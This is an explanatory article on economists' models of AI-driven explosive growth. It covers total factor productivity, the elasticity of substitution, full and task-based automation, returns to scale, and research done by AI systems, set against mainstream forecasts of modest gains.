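# Economists who model explosive growth from AI, and their dispute with the mainstream of the profession

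## How economists describe growth, and what would count as explosive

Economists disagree about how much artificial intelligence (AI) will raise economic growth, the rate at which a country's or the world's output increases. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century. A minority of academic economists have built models in which AI raises growth to 15, 20 or 30 percent a year, or in which growth has no upper limit. The best-known modest estimate, by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, is a productivity gain of less than 1 percent over a whole decade.

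Most economists hold views much closer to Acemoglu's. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year, a little above the usual baseline forecasts of 1.7 to 2.0 percent.

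Both sides work with the same textbook theory. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but they write that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. With the right parameter values, an extended version of an undergraduate model produces explosive growth. Much of the dispute is therefore about the size of a few quantities, which need to be defined.

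### Output, inputs and the residual

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the world. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. Real GDP divided by population gives GDP per head, the usual measure of average income.

Output can grow because firms use more capital (machines, buildings, software), because people work more hours or bring more skill to them, or because the same inputs yield more than before. Economists call this last part total factor productivity, or TFP, and they find it by subtraction:

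$$g_{TFP} = g_Y - (s_K\, g_K + s_L\, g_L)$$

Here $g$ stands for a growth rate, $Y$ for output, $K$ for capital and $L$ for labour. The weights $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the shares of income that go to capital and labour.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) gives the latest full-year figures for US private business outside farming. Output grew 2.6 percent in 2025. Capital input grew 2.7 percent and labour input 1.1 percent, for a weighted average of 1.7 percent. TFP growth, the remainder, was 0.8 percent (the figures differ by a tenth because of rounding). TFP growth averaged 0.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and 1.0 percent from 2019 to 2025, so even an extra half a percentage point a year from AI would be a big change.

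Total factor productivity (TFP) is a residual, and it captures much besides technology. The notes to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series also list efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources as sources of TFP growth. A gain in TFP is also different from a gain in GDP. If AI prompts firms to build data centres, the construction raises capital input, and therefore GDP, without raising TFP. Forecasts of TFP and GDP are often compared as if they were forecasts of the same quantity.

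### Two regularities

Fernald and Jones (2014) plotted US GDP per person from 1870 on a ratio scale, on which steady growth makes a straight line, and found a trend of 1.95 percent a year. An updated chart by Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, shows 2.0 percent, which multiplies income about nineteenfold over 150 years. The Depression and the Second World War appear as a dip and a rebound, after which the line continues much as before.

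Charles Jones, the Stanford growth economist behind both charts, had earlier called this record "surprisingly stable" (Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*). It is surprising because electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived without visibly changing the trend. Perhaps, as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) suggests, it took all of these inventions just to keep growth at 2 percent. AI could then be the next invention that keeps growth at that rate.

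But 150 years of growth in one leading economy is only one of the records we could use. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, looks at world output over 10,000 years and finds growth speeding up. Annual growth first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The early figures are shaky. Davidson gives the recent, better data more weight for forecasts of the near future and the long series more weight for distant ones, which seems about right. The long series does at least show that tenfold increases in the growth rate have happened before, though they took centuries.

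The other regularity is in how national income is divided. The capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital, and the labour share is the rest. Economists long treated the split as roughly constant. The US labour share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr, reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

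The labour share has kept falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) draws on a series that goes back to 1947. In the third quarter the share was again below its level of a year earlier, by 1.6 percent, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series. The decline began two decades before chatbots, so it would be rash to attribute it to AI. GDN Online, reporting the second-quarter figure, pointed to weaker unions and globalisation. Levels also vary with the measure used. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts its projections from a labour share of 60 percent.

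Any model of AI and growth has to account for the fact that workers kept their share of income for fifty years after 1950, even though machines improved enormously. Whether that should continue depends largely on one parameter.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. For example, if wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital, and firms respond by using σ percent more capital per worker, then the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is σ. Inputs are called gross substitutes if their elasticity is above one and gross complements if it is below one.

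The dividing line falls at one because of what happens to income shares. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write out the standard formulas, from which the ratio of the two shares follows:

$$\frac{s_K}{s_L} = \left(\frac{BK}{AL}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

$B$ is the productivity of capital and $A$ is the productivity of labour, so $BK$ is "effective" capital, in which a machine that works twice as fast counts as two.

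Suppose capital receives 40 percent of income and labour 60 percent, a ratio of 0.67, and effective capital per worker then doubles.

- With σ = 1.25 the power is 0.2. Two to the power 0.2 is 1.15, the ratio rises to 0.77, and the capital share goes up to about 43 percent.
- With σ = 0.5 the power is −1. The ratio halves to 0.33, and the capital share drops to 25 percent. Capital has become so plentiful next to labour that the return on each effective unit falls by more than half.
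- With σ = 1 the power is zero and the shares stay where they were.

Doubling capital once raises output per worker by similar amounts in the two cases, 33 percent with σ at 1.25 and 25 percent with σ at 0.5. After ten doublings with σ at 1.25, capital takes 73 percent of income and output per worker is about 52 times its starting level. After ten doublings with σ at 0.5, capital takes less than a tenth of 1 percent of income and output per worker is up by two-thirds. More capital will not raise it further, because labour has become the constraint.

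Ten doublings is no stretch where computers are concerned. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, put the fall in the cost of a standard computation at 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2012, which works out at ten halvings in about a decade. (The 1.25 in the example is the value he used to simulate runaway growth.)

The example holds fixed which jobs machines do, but automation changes that. Many of the recent papers therefore use a task-based model, in which output requires many tasks, people or machines do each one, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. In the version that Korinek and colleagues use, capital and labour are perfect substitutes within any one task, but the elasticity of substitution across tasks is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti point out that once firms can reassign tasks, the elasticity between capital and labour no longer equals the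 one across tasks. Nordhaus considers a different elasticity, which measures how readily consumers replace other goods with information goods. Saying that "σ is below one" is therefore nearly meaningless unless the reader knows which two things σ relates.

### From growth rates to levels

People are bad at judging compound growth, so the gap between 5 percent and 15 percent annual growth sounds smaller than it is. Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Doubling income in 15 years takes 4.7 percent a year. A tenfold rise takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate makes it a hundredfold.

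| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 15% | 5.0 | 8.1 times | 66 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 20% | 3.8 | 15 times | 237 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | 2,620 times |

Growth will not jump overnight, and a slow start means it must be faster later to reach the same target. If the economy is to double in 15 years but grows at 2 percent a year for the first five, it must grow at 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten.

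*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts a 7 percent gain in GDP over ten years to 0.68 percent a year. A forecast that AI will add 7 percent to GDP is therefore much more modest than a forecast that AI will raise growth to 7 percent a year, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Thresholds in use

Explosive growth means growth at about ten times today's rate. An economic singularity is a path on which the growth rate itself keeps rising. An economy that grew at a steady 30 percent a year forever would have explosive growth but no singularity.

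In some models, a rising growth rate makes output infinite at a finite date. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, write the condition as $dY/dt \propto Y^c$ with $c$ greater than one. If $c = 2$, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. An economy that starts at 2 percent annual growth would then reach infinite output after 50 years. Its growth would pass 30 percent only a little over three years before the end, so it would look fairly ordinary for most of that time. The end date is best read as the point by which the model has stopped applying.

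Authors put the bar for fast growth in different places, and some of them have had to be very exact about it. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill, with three others, agreed the terms of a *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) at odds that imply a 20 percent chance of the fast outcome. Here it is beside the other thresholds:

| Threshold | Where it comes from | What has to grow |
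|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | Moll and Imas | GDP of advanced economies, in the next 10 to 15 years |
| 15% in one year | *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* | US real GDP per head, by the end of 2033 |
| 15% a year | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | US total GDP, by 2030 |
| 20% a year | Nordhaus | Output in a simulated economy with a constant workforce |
| 20–30% a year | Ajeya Cotra, as cited by Davidson | World output; her mark for transformative AI |
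| 30% a year | Davidson | World output, at some point by 2100 |
| 30% above the previous maximum | Erdil and Besiroglu | World output, in one year |

Cotra's entry quantifies the looser idea of transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but in much less time.

Growth can meet one of these thresholds without meeting another. "Ten times today's rate" is about 20 percent for income per head in the richest countries and about 30 percent for world output, because the world total also includes population growth and faster growth in poorer countries that are catching up. The area measured matters even more. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30 percent in a year while everyone else grew by 3 percent, world output would rise by less than 10 percent, which is too little to meet Davidson's definition of explosive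 growth even though that country's own growth was explosive.

Dividing by population makes little difference while population grows slowly, but the bettors specified that only human beings count, in case statisticians ever include AI systems. They also measure growth from the previous peak, because an economy that shrinks by a fifth and then recovers grows 25 percent during the recovery without becoming richer than it was before. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition also guards against this. One year of fast enough growth would settle the bet, whereas a singularity requires the growth rate to keep rising.

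Economists who take explosive growth seriously, including Erdil and Besiroglu, argue that machines able to do nearly all human work would let investment increase the supply of labour, and that growth could then rise about tenfold. Jones, Tonetti and others who expect a slow acceleration accept much of that mechanism but think that weak links, the essential tasks that people still have to do, will hold back the gains for decades. Acemoglu and others who expect modest gains base their estimates on the tasks that AI can profitably take on within about ten years. Acemoglu's estimate is around 0.07 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year.

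## The case for explosive growth when machines can replace workers

Since at least the 1960s, economists have asked how machines that can do human work would affect growth. Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of computer science, wrote in *The Shape of Automation* (1965) that computers would, "in our time", be able to do anything a man can do. Yet he expected a "not greatly accelerated" rise in productivity. Nordhaus, who quotes both predictions, thinks the second is hard to reconcile with the first.

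Simon reasoned from the cost of producing one unit of output, which under competition equals its price (here set to one):

$$w\,a_L + (1+r)\,a_K = 1$$

Here $w$ is the wage, $r$ is the interest rate, and $a_L$ and $a_K$ are the labour and capital needed per unit of output. A better technology lowers $a_L$ or $a_K$, so wages or interest must rise until cost equals price again. Simon thought that savers would supply capital at a nearly constant interest rate, so almost all of the gain would go to wages. But he also assumed that capital's share of income was nearly constant, so he never considered an economy in which that share rises towards 100 percent.

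In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, added machines that substitute for people to a textbook growth model. He found that the steady growth rate could easily rise tenfold or more, while wages could fall as fast as computer prices. A later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adds a transition. Computers are expensive at first and do only the few jobs where they have the largest advantage, so they mostly make people more productive and wages rise. Eventually they do most jobs, and wages can fall. Erdil and Besiroglu report that, in Hanson's figures, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to near the rate at which computing improves, which he put at 40 percent.

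### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus set out to find the conditions under which better computers would speed up the whole economy. His model has two inputs. One is information capital (computers, software and related equipment), which improves quickly. The other is labour, into which he folds everything else, and which grows slowly or not at all. Households save a fixed fraction of output and invest it:

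$$Y = F(BK,\,L), \qquad \dot K = sY - \delta K$$

$B$ is the productivity of capital and rises at a constant rate $h$. The saving rate is $s$, and $\delta$ is depreciation, the fraction of capital that wears out each year. $\dot K$ is the yearly change in capital. Output growth is then a weighted average of the growth of the two inputs:

$$g_Y = s_K\,(h + g_K) + (1-s_K)\,n, \qquad g_K = s\,\frac{Y}{K} - \delta$$

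The weight $s_K$ is capital's share of income, as before, and $n$ is the growth rate of labour. Effective capital grows faster than labour, so the outcome depends on how $s_K$ changes, which is determined by the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour.

- With σ below one, capital's share shrinks towards zero. Growth falls to $n$, and output per person stops growing altogether, however fast computers improve.
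- With σ equal to one, the share is constant and growth settles at $n + h\,s_K/(1-s_K)$. If capital receives a third of income and improves by 10 percent a year, output per worker grows by 5 percent a year.
- With σ above one, capital's share rises towards one and the labour term drops out. Output becomes proportional to effective capital, $Y = cBK$ for some constant $c$, and so output per unit of capital, $cB$, rises at the rate $h$ for ever.

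Putting the last result back into the growth equation gives

$$g_Y = h + s\,cB - \delta$$

and since $B$ keeps rising, so does the growth rate. Suppose that people save 25 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, capital improves by 10 percent a year and a unit of capital yields a third of a unit of output. Once labour no longer matters, growth is 13 percent. Seven years later a unit of capital yields twice as much and growth is 22 percent. After another seven years growth is 38 percent, and after seven more it is 72 percent.

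This is an economic singularity in the sense that growth keeps accelerating, though output stays finite at every date. Growth accelerates only if the economy can produce more capital and each new unit is better than the last.

Nordhaus found the result surprising enough to check it by simulation, assuming a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10 percent a year and σ of 1.25. Growth changes little for decades. It passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share passes 80 percent, and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. The wait is long because capital starts with a low share, and a fast-growing input with a small weight adds little to total growth. If capital improves more slowly, the wait is much longer.

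By year 80 of this simulation, wages are growing by 200 percent a year, even though nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. In a model of this kind, the wage is proportional to output per worker raised to the power 1/σ, which is 0.8 here. So when output per worker rises tenfold, the wage rises a little more than sixfold and labour's share of income falls by 37 percent. Wages keep rising because each worker still makes an enormous stock of machines slightly more productive, which adds a lot of output.

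That depends on σ being finite. If machines can replace some workers perfectly, those workers' wages fall along with the price of the machines. Nordhaus gives the example of the nineteenth century's "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once. Employers paid them a premium until adding machines spread around 1900, and then stopped hiring them.

### The version with spending instead of production

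In a second model by Nordhaus, computers speed up growth by changing what people buy. The economist William Baumol had argued that services with slow productivity growth become relatively expensive and absorb more and more spending, which drags down average growth. In Nordhaus's model, average growth rises if information goods get cheaper and people buy so much more of them that total spending on these goods rises.

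The relevant σ here is the elasticity of substitution between information goods and other goods in consumption. If productivity grows at the rates $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the two sectors, the ratio of spending on information goods to spending on everything else grows at

$$(\sigma - 1)(h_1 - h_2)$$

If σ is 1.25 and productivity grows 10 percent a year in one sector and not at all in the other, the ratio rises by 2.5 percent a year. Computers made up about 2.0 percent of consumer spending in 2000. At this pace their share would reach 2.6 percent a decade later, which Nordhaus says is almost exactly what happened, but it would take more than 150 years to reach half.

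Even then there is no singularity. Average growth can rise only to the growth rate of the fastest sector, 10 percent in the example, because buying more computers does not make the computer industry improve faster. In the production model, by contrast, extra output goes back into building more machines.

### Growth under full automation

Nordhaus's model never quite gets rid of workers. The arithmetic is simpler under full automation, when machines can do every task that production requires. Output is then proportional to capital, and output grows as fast as the capital stock does:

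$$g_Y = s\,\frac{Y}{K} - \delta$$

With 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, everything depends on output per unit of capital.

| Output per unit of capital, per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.4 | 30% |

Full automation does not by itself produce explosive growth. An economy run entirely by robots would grow about as fast as today's world economy if the robots took three years to produce output equal to their own value. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe the ratio of yearly output to the robots' value as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year.

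What would the ratio be? The present US figure is about 0.4, but people as well as machines produce that output, so it says little about machines on their own. Erdil and Besiroglu approach the question through the cost of a machine worker. In their model an AI system that does the work of one person costs $\bar c$ dollars to build, and the economy divides its investment between such systems and ordinary capital. They assume no technological progress at all. Growth then passes 30 percent a year if

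$$\bar c \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

They estimate $\bar c$ as the cost of enough 2023 hardware to match the computation of a human brain, which they assume performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. That comes to about $15,000 per worker. At that price, the condition holds if the economy saves 20 percent of its output, which is an ordinary rate.

The estimate is sensitive to how much computation the brain performs. If the brain performs ten times as much as they assume, which is within the range of estimates they cite, the economy would have to save everything it produced. But they expect the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold error in about eight years.

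Physical work is a bigger problem for this argument than mental work. Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the cost of robots, though they mention that an industrial robot costs around $100,000. If every machine worker needed one, $\bar c$ would be $115,000 and the required saving rate would be 83 percent. Much work doesn't require a robot, and robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them, but explosive growth in this model depends on cheap robots at least as much as on capable software.

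Machines do not have to become cheap for full automation to start paying, however. Trammell and Korinek, building on Hanson, let a firm choose between equipping its workers and building robots to replace them. A robot pays once

$$\frac{K}{L} > \bar c\,\frac{s_K}{1-s_K}$$

where $\bar c$ is again the cost of a machine that can do one person's work. The United States has about $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, or $424,000 per worker. If capital receives a third of income, a machine that could do everything a worker does, and lasted as long as other equipment, would already be worth buying at $850,000. As the country grows richer and wages rise, that price rises too. Trammell and Korinek conclude that as long as such machines are possible at some cost, the economy will probably adopt them eventually, whether or not current data show any sign of it.

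### What changes the result

Trammell and Korinek's main contribution is to sort the models in this literature by what machines can replace and what else limits production. Their results for automated production, given below, assume that capital keeps improving.

| What machines can replace | Growth | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in all production, imperfectly | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Rise ever faster |
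| Workers in all production, perfectly | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Workers who make machines, but only partly those who make consumer goods | Keeps accelerating | Can stay constant | Rise ever faster |
| Workers in all production, imperfectly, with natural resources also needed | Higher but steady | Falls to zero | May rise or fall |
| Workers in all production, perfectly, with natural resources also needed | Higher but steady | Falls to zero | Fall towards zero |

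"Imperfectly" here still means an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one. Trammell and Korinek accept that the elasticity is no higher than one today, and describe what would follow if AI raised it. When machines also do the research, output can become infinite in finite time.

Growth rises in every row, but what happens to wages varies widely. A prediction of explosive growth therefore implies little about pay, and the growth models as a group don't support the claim that wages will collapse.

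In the third row's case, robots build robots without human help, but making consumer goods still requires people, with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of exactly one. Consumption then grows quickly and workers keep their share of income. If the elasticity in consumer goods were slightly lower, human labour would hold consumption back, and if it were slightly higher, labour's share would fall to zero. Trammell and Korinek set the case aside because it needs that exact value.

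Natural resources matter more. If land, energy and minerals always receive 5 percent of income, slightly more than they do now, growth can no longer accelerate forever. It settles at the TFP growth rate divided by the resource share. With TFP growth of 0.8 percent, the US figure for 2025, that is 16 percent a year. Without automation, the same TFP growth would support 1.2 percent growth in output per person, because capital could not replace labour, which receives two-thirds of income.

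A resource share of 10 percent would halve the figure to 8 percent. If resources were gross complements to everything else, their share would rise as output grew, and growth would eventually stop. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this limit is close, since people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that land and energy leave room for output to grow about a hundredfold even if nobody learns to use them more efficiently. That would allow explosive growth of 30 percent a year, but for less than 18 years.

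Trammell and Korinek show that consumption still grows at an accelerating rate when households choose how much to save, rather than saving at a fixed rate. People might save less as they become rich, but the return on saving also rises as machines improve. The result holds unless people become ever less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer.

Measurement is another difficulty. These models have one good or a few, whereas real GDP growth is an average over many goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research institute, Trammell pointed out that a new good starts with a tiny share of spending, gains a large share as it becomes affordable, and loses it again once it is abundant. Goods that machines can make in near-infinite quantities would be almost free, so they would carry little weight in the average. Measured growth could therefore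 stay modest for a while even in a fully automated economy that was changing radically. Trammell doubts that this effect would keep growth near today's rate indefinitely, and he thinks growth will more likely than not become ten times faster within five decades.

### Automating one task at a time

Full automation will not arrive in one step, so several economists have used task-based models to study the transition. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh do this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any cognitive task about as well as a person. In a simplified version by Trammell and Korinek, output requires many tasks that are gross complements. Machines can do a fraction $b$ of these tasks as well as people can, and only people can do the rest.

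As long as capital is plentiful relative to the tasks it can do, firms use machines for all of those and put people on the others. More automation then helps workers. It concentrates them on fewer tasks, each of which becomes scarce and valuable next to everything the machines produce. This changes when

$$\frac{K}{b} < \frac{L}{1-b}$$

that is, when there is less capital for each automatable task than labour for each remaining one. Some people then go back to tasks that machines can also do, and an extra person is worth exactly as much as an extra machine.

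Suppose an economy has enough machines per worker to do the work of 20 people, and its elasticity of substitution across tasks is 0.5. If no task can be automated, the machines are useless, and we can set both output per worker and the wage to 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| 90% | 19.8 | 3.9 |
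| 95% or more | 21 | 1 |

In the model, wages rise substantially until about 80 percent of tasks are automated, then fall back to their starting level while output keeps rising. Korinek and Suh find the same rise and fall when they fit their model to economic data and let automation reach 100 percent at a finite date. The outcome depends on whether automation outpaces the accumulation of capital. If it does so permanently, the economy grows as it would under full automation, even before machines can do the last task. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise in wages a robust result, but not the later fall. The final wage depends on how productive people are at tasks that machines can also do, and economists cannot determine that using data from an economy that still needs people.

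Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar model to argue that partial automation could be enough for a burst of explosive growth. Let $f$ be the fraction of tasks that machines cannot do cheaply, and suppose that the automated tasks become practically free. Output then rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

where σ is the elasticity of substitution across tasks. If a tenth of tasks remain and σ is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Ten times as many people on each remaining task would account for a tenfold rise, and the rest comes from replacing a little of what people do with a lot of what machines do.

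This is a one-time gain, so its effect on growth depends on how long it takes. A hundredfold rise in output means growth of 58 percent a year if it takes ten years, but less than 10 percent if it takes 50. The size of the gain is also very sensitive to the assumptions. If a quarter of tasks remain unautomated and σ is one-third, output rises only eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu consider those values pessimistic, but they take their range for σ from estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which is not the same as the elasticity across tasks. They also concede that "practically free" is generous, since they reckon that all the computers in the world at the time could have run at most 100 million human-level workers. They rightly regard this as the weakest of their three arguments for explosive growth. The other two concern the fast-growing stock of machine workers and returns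 to scale.

In all these models, the speed at which machines learn new tasks is an assumption. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) derive it in *Data-Driven Automation*. AI systems learn a task from data, and firms generate data about a task by doing it. More data makes machines better at the tasks they already do and lets them take over new ones, which raises output and generates more data. Data does not wear out, though each extra piece helps less than the one before.

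With a fixed stock of capital, this loop is slow. If tasks are complements, people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero as a power of time, so each halving takes longer than the last. But Farboodi and colleagues prove that if households can also invest in more machines, output becomes infinite at a finite date, with every task automated. This holds even if tasks are strong complements and the returns to data diminish steeply.

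The reason is visible in a stripped-down version. Suppose that output is $BK$ and that, through data, the productivity of capital rises with output as $B = Y^{\omega}$. Growth is then at least

$$g_Y \ge s\,Y^{\omega} - \delta$$

Any $\omega$ above zero is enough for explosive growth. More output makes capital more productive, which speeds up growth and raises output further, a feedback loop that neither data nor capital can produce alone.

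Nordhaus took the 10 percent improvement in capital as given and required an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one from the start. This model needs neither assumption. It allows capital and labour to be complements for a long time, until data has made machines good enough to take over nearly everything.

But the theorem proves that a date exists without fixing it, so it is weaker as a forecast than it sounds. In the stripped-down version without depreciation, going from 2 percent growth to infinite output takes 50 years if $\omega$ is 1, as in the earlier example, and 500 years if $\omega$ is 0.1. The model also assumes that, with enough data, a machine will eventually be better value than a person at any task. Because this is an assumption, the theorem gives no reason to reject the view that certain tasks will always need people.

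### The knife-edge objection

Economists call models in which output is proportional to capital "AK models", after the formula $Y = AK$, and have long distrusted them. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, makes the standard complaint against Davidson and against Erdil and Besiroglu, that explosive growth is a trivial consequence of picking the right exponent on capital. If output is $AK^{\beta}$ and β is exactly one, growth continues forever at a constant rate. If β is slightly below one, each addition to capital yields less than the last, and growth fades away. If β is slightly above one, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

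But there is a good reason to choose an exponent near one. Copying a factory along with its machines and workers should double the output. Investment today can copy the machines but not the workers, so the exponent on capital alone is closer to a third. With full automation, machines do the workers' jobs, so investment can copy everything except inputs such as land. A resource share of 5 percent therefore gives an exponent of 0.95.

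If β is only slightly below one, growth also slows much less than the objection implies. In the fully automated economy that starts at 20 percent growth, with β of 0.95 and no technological progress, the capital stock is still growing by 15 percent a year after it has expanded a hundredfold. Growth does eventually fade, as the critics say, but only after the economy has become unrecognisable. The critics would have a much stronger case with β of 0.68, because growth drops to 7 percent after a tenfold expansion and to under 1 percent after a hundredfold one. Whether β is exactly one therefore matters much more for whether growth can last for ever than for whether it could be very fast for a few decades.

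Erdil and Besiroglu reply differently, with an argument from returns to scale. A growing economy also spends more on research, and better technology raises the output of all its capital. They take a figure of 0.32 from published estimates of how research effort turns into productivity, so doubling research effort eventually raises TFP by a factor of $2^{0.32}$, or 1.25. If β is 0.68, doubling capital raises output by a factor of 1.60, and the two effects together exactly double output (1.60 × 1.25 = 2). For any β above 0.68, doubling the inputs more than doubles output, and growth accelerates. This replaces the knife edge with a wide range of values, and Erdil and Besiroglu think the evidence on returns to scale puts the real economy well inside it.

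The Foundation for American Innovation post quotes this reply and rejects it. It argues mainly that the 0.32 comes from an economy with human researchers and would drift towards zero as AI researchers multiplied, unless there were a major technological breakthrough. The post also questions whether increasing returns in one industry add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may get better at making pizza the more it makes, but people tire of pizza and turn to hamburgers, and ideas about pizza do not necessarily help with making those.

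Its author still expects AI to speed up growth for a limited time, perhaps dramatically, and mainly doubts that growth could stay at 30 percent a year. The objection about research is more serious, because the width of the range depends directly on that number. If the number fell from 0.32 to 0.1, β would have to exceed 0.9 for growth to accelerate.

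## The case for explosive growth when machines do research

The return to research effort, which Erdil and Besiroglu put at 0.32, matters even more if machines do the research, because better technology then increases the supply of researchers.

The usual starting point is semi-endogenous growth theory, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In this theory growth comes from research, but new ideas get harder to find. Leaving out a constant, the idea production function is

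$$\dot A = A^{\phi} R^{\lambda}$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot A$ is the amount added each year and $R$ is research effort. The exponent λ is normally at most one, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if the easy ideas have gone. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate of technology:

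$$g_A = \frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{1-\phi}}$$

If φ is below one, every advance increases the effort it takes to keep growth where it is.

Now suppose that people do all the research and their number grows at a rate $n$. If technology grows too fast, the denominator outpaces the numerator and growth slows down. If technology grows too slowly, the opposite happens. Growth therefore settles at

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\,n$$

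Trammell and Korinek take λ/(1−φ) to be about 1/3 for the whole economy, an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, a research workforce that grows by 3 percent a year produces TFP growth of 1 percent a year. If the workforce stops growing, TFP growth fades towards zero. Slower population growth will probably mean slower growth in the number of researchers, so Davidson considers stagnation this century as plausible as explosive growth.

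### When more technology meant more people

The number of researchers once depended on technology. Davidson attributes the long acceleration in world growth to a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas.

The same equation shows how strong that loop could be. If population rises until income per head is back at subsistence, and land receives a quarter of income, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 4 percent more people, so research effort grows in proportion to $A^4$. Growth then accelerates if λ/(1−φ) is above 1/4, and even the low modern estimate of 1/3 exceeds that threshold.

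The loop broke around 1880, when families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and growth in income per head levelled off. AI could restore the loop, because an economy with more output can build more AI systems even if it doesn't raise more children.

A curve that Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE reaches infinity in 2047. The curve is a poor forecast because the feedback loop behind it has broken. Davidson's argument depends only on the explanation for why growth stopped accelerating. That explanation is plausible, but growth has stopped accelerating in this way only once, and other explanations could also fit.

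### Research by machines on a fixed stock of chips

AI researchers could multiply faster than people ever did. They could even multiply without any new hardware, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them. If $C$ is a fixed amount of computing power and $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, research effort is $R = AC$, and growth becomes

$$g_A = C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-(1-\phi)}$$

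When λ/(1−φ) is above one, the exponent on $A$ is positive. Each improvement then adds more to research effort than the growing difficulty of finding ideas takes away, and progress accelerates until $A$ reaches infinity at a finite date. When the ratio is below one, progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

The table works through a case on each side. In both, software starts out improving at a rate that would double its efficiency in a year, and λ is 0.6. The value of 1−φ is 1.8 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

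| Software efficiency | Time needed if λ/(1−φ) = 1/3 | Time needed if λ/(1−φ) = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 32 times | 76 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,024 times | 4,900 years | 7.2 years |
| Infinite | Never | 14.4 years |

The economy-wide estimate of 1/3 suggests that AI research is on the slow side, but Trammell and Korinek note that returns to research vary widely between industries. Semiconductors improved about five times as fast as their research workforce grew, which implies a ratio of about 5. In AI software, the computation required for a given capability has roughly halved each year. That is slightly faster than the number of researchers has grown, which implies a ratio above 1. Both figures are calculated as if all of an industry's progress came from its own researchers, though some of it may have come from ideas developed elsewhere.

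AI researchers might also be better than human ones at turning effort into ideas. As research expanded, it drew in people who were less suited to it, whereas a company can copy its best AI system as often as it likes. One estimate that corrects for researchers becoming less suited to the work puts the economy-wide ratio at 3/5, which is still below one. A large AI system might also combine more ideas at once than a brain can hold. Both differences are reasons to expect a higher ratio.

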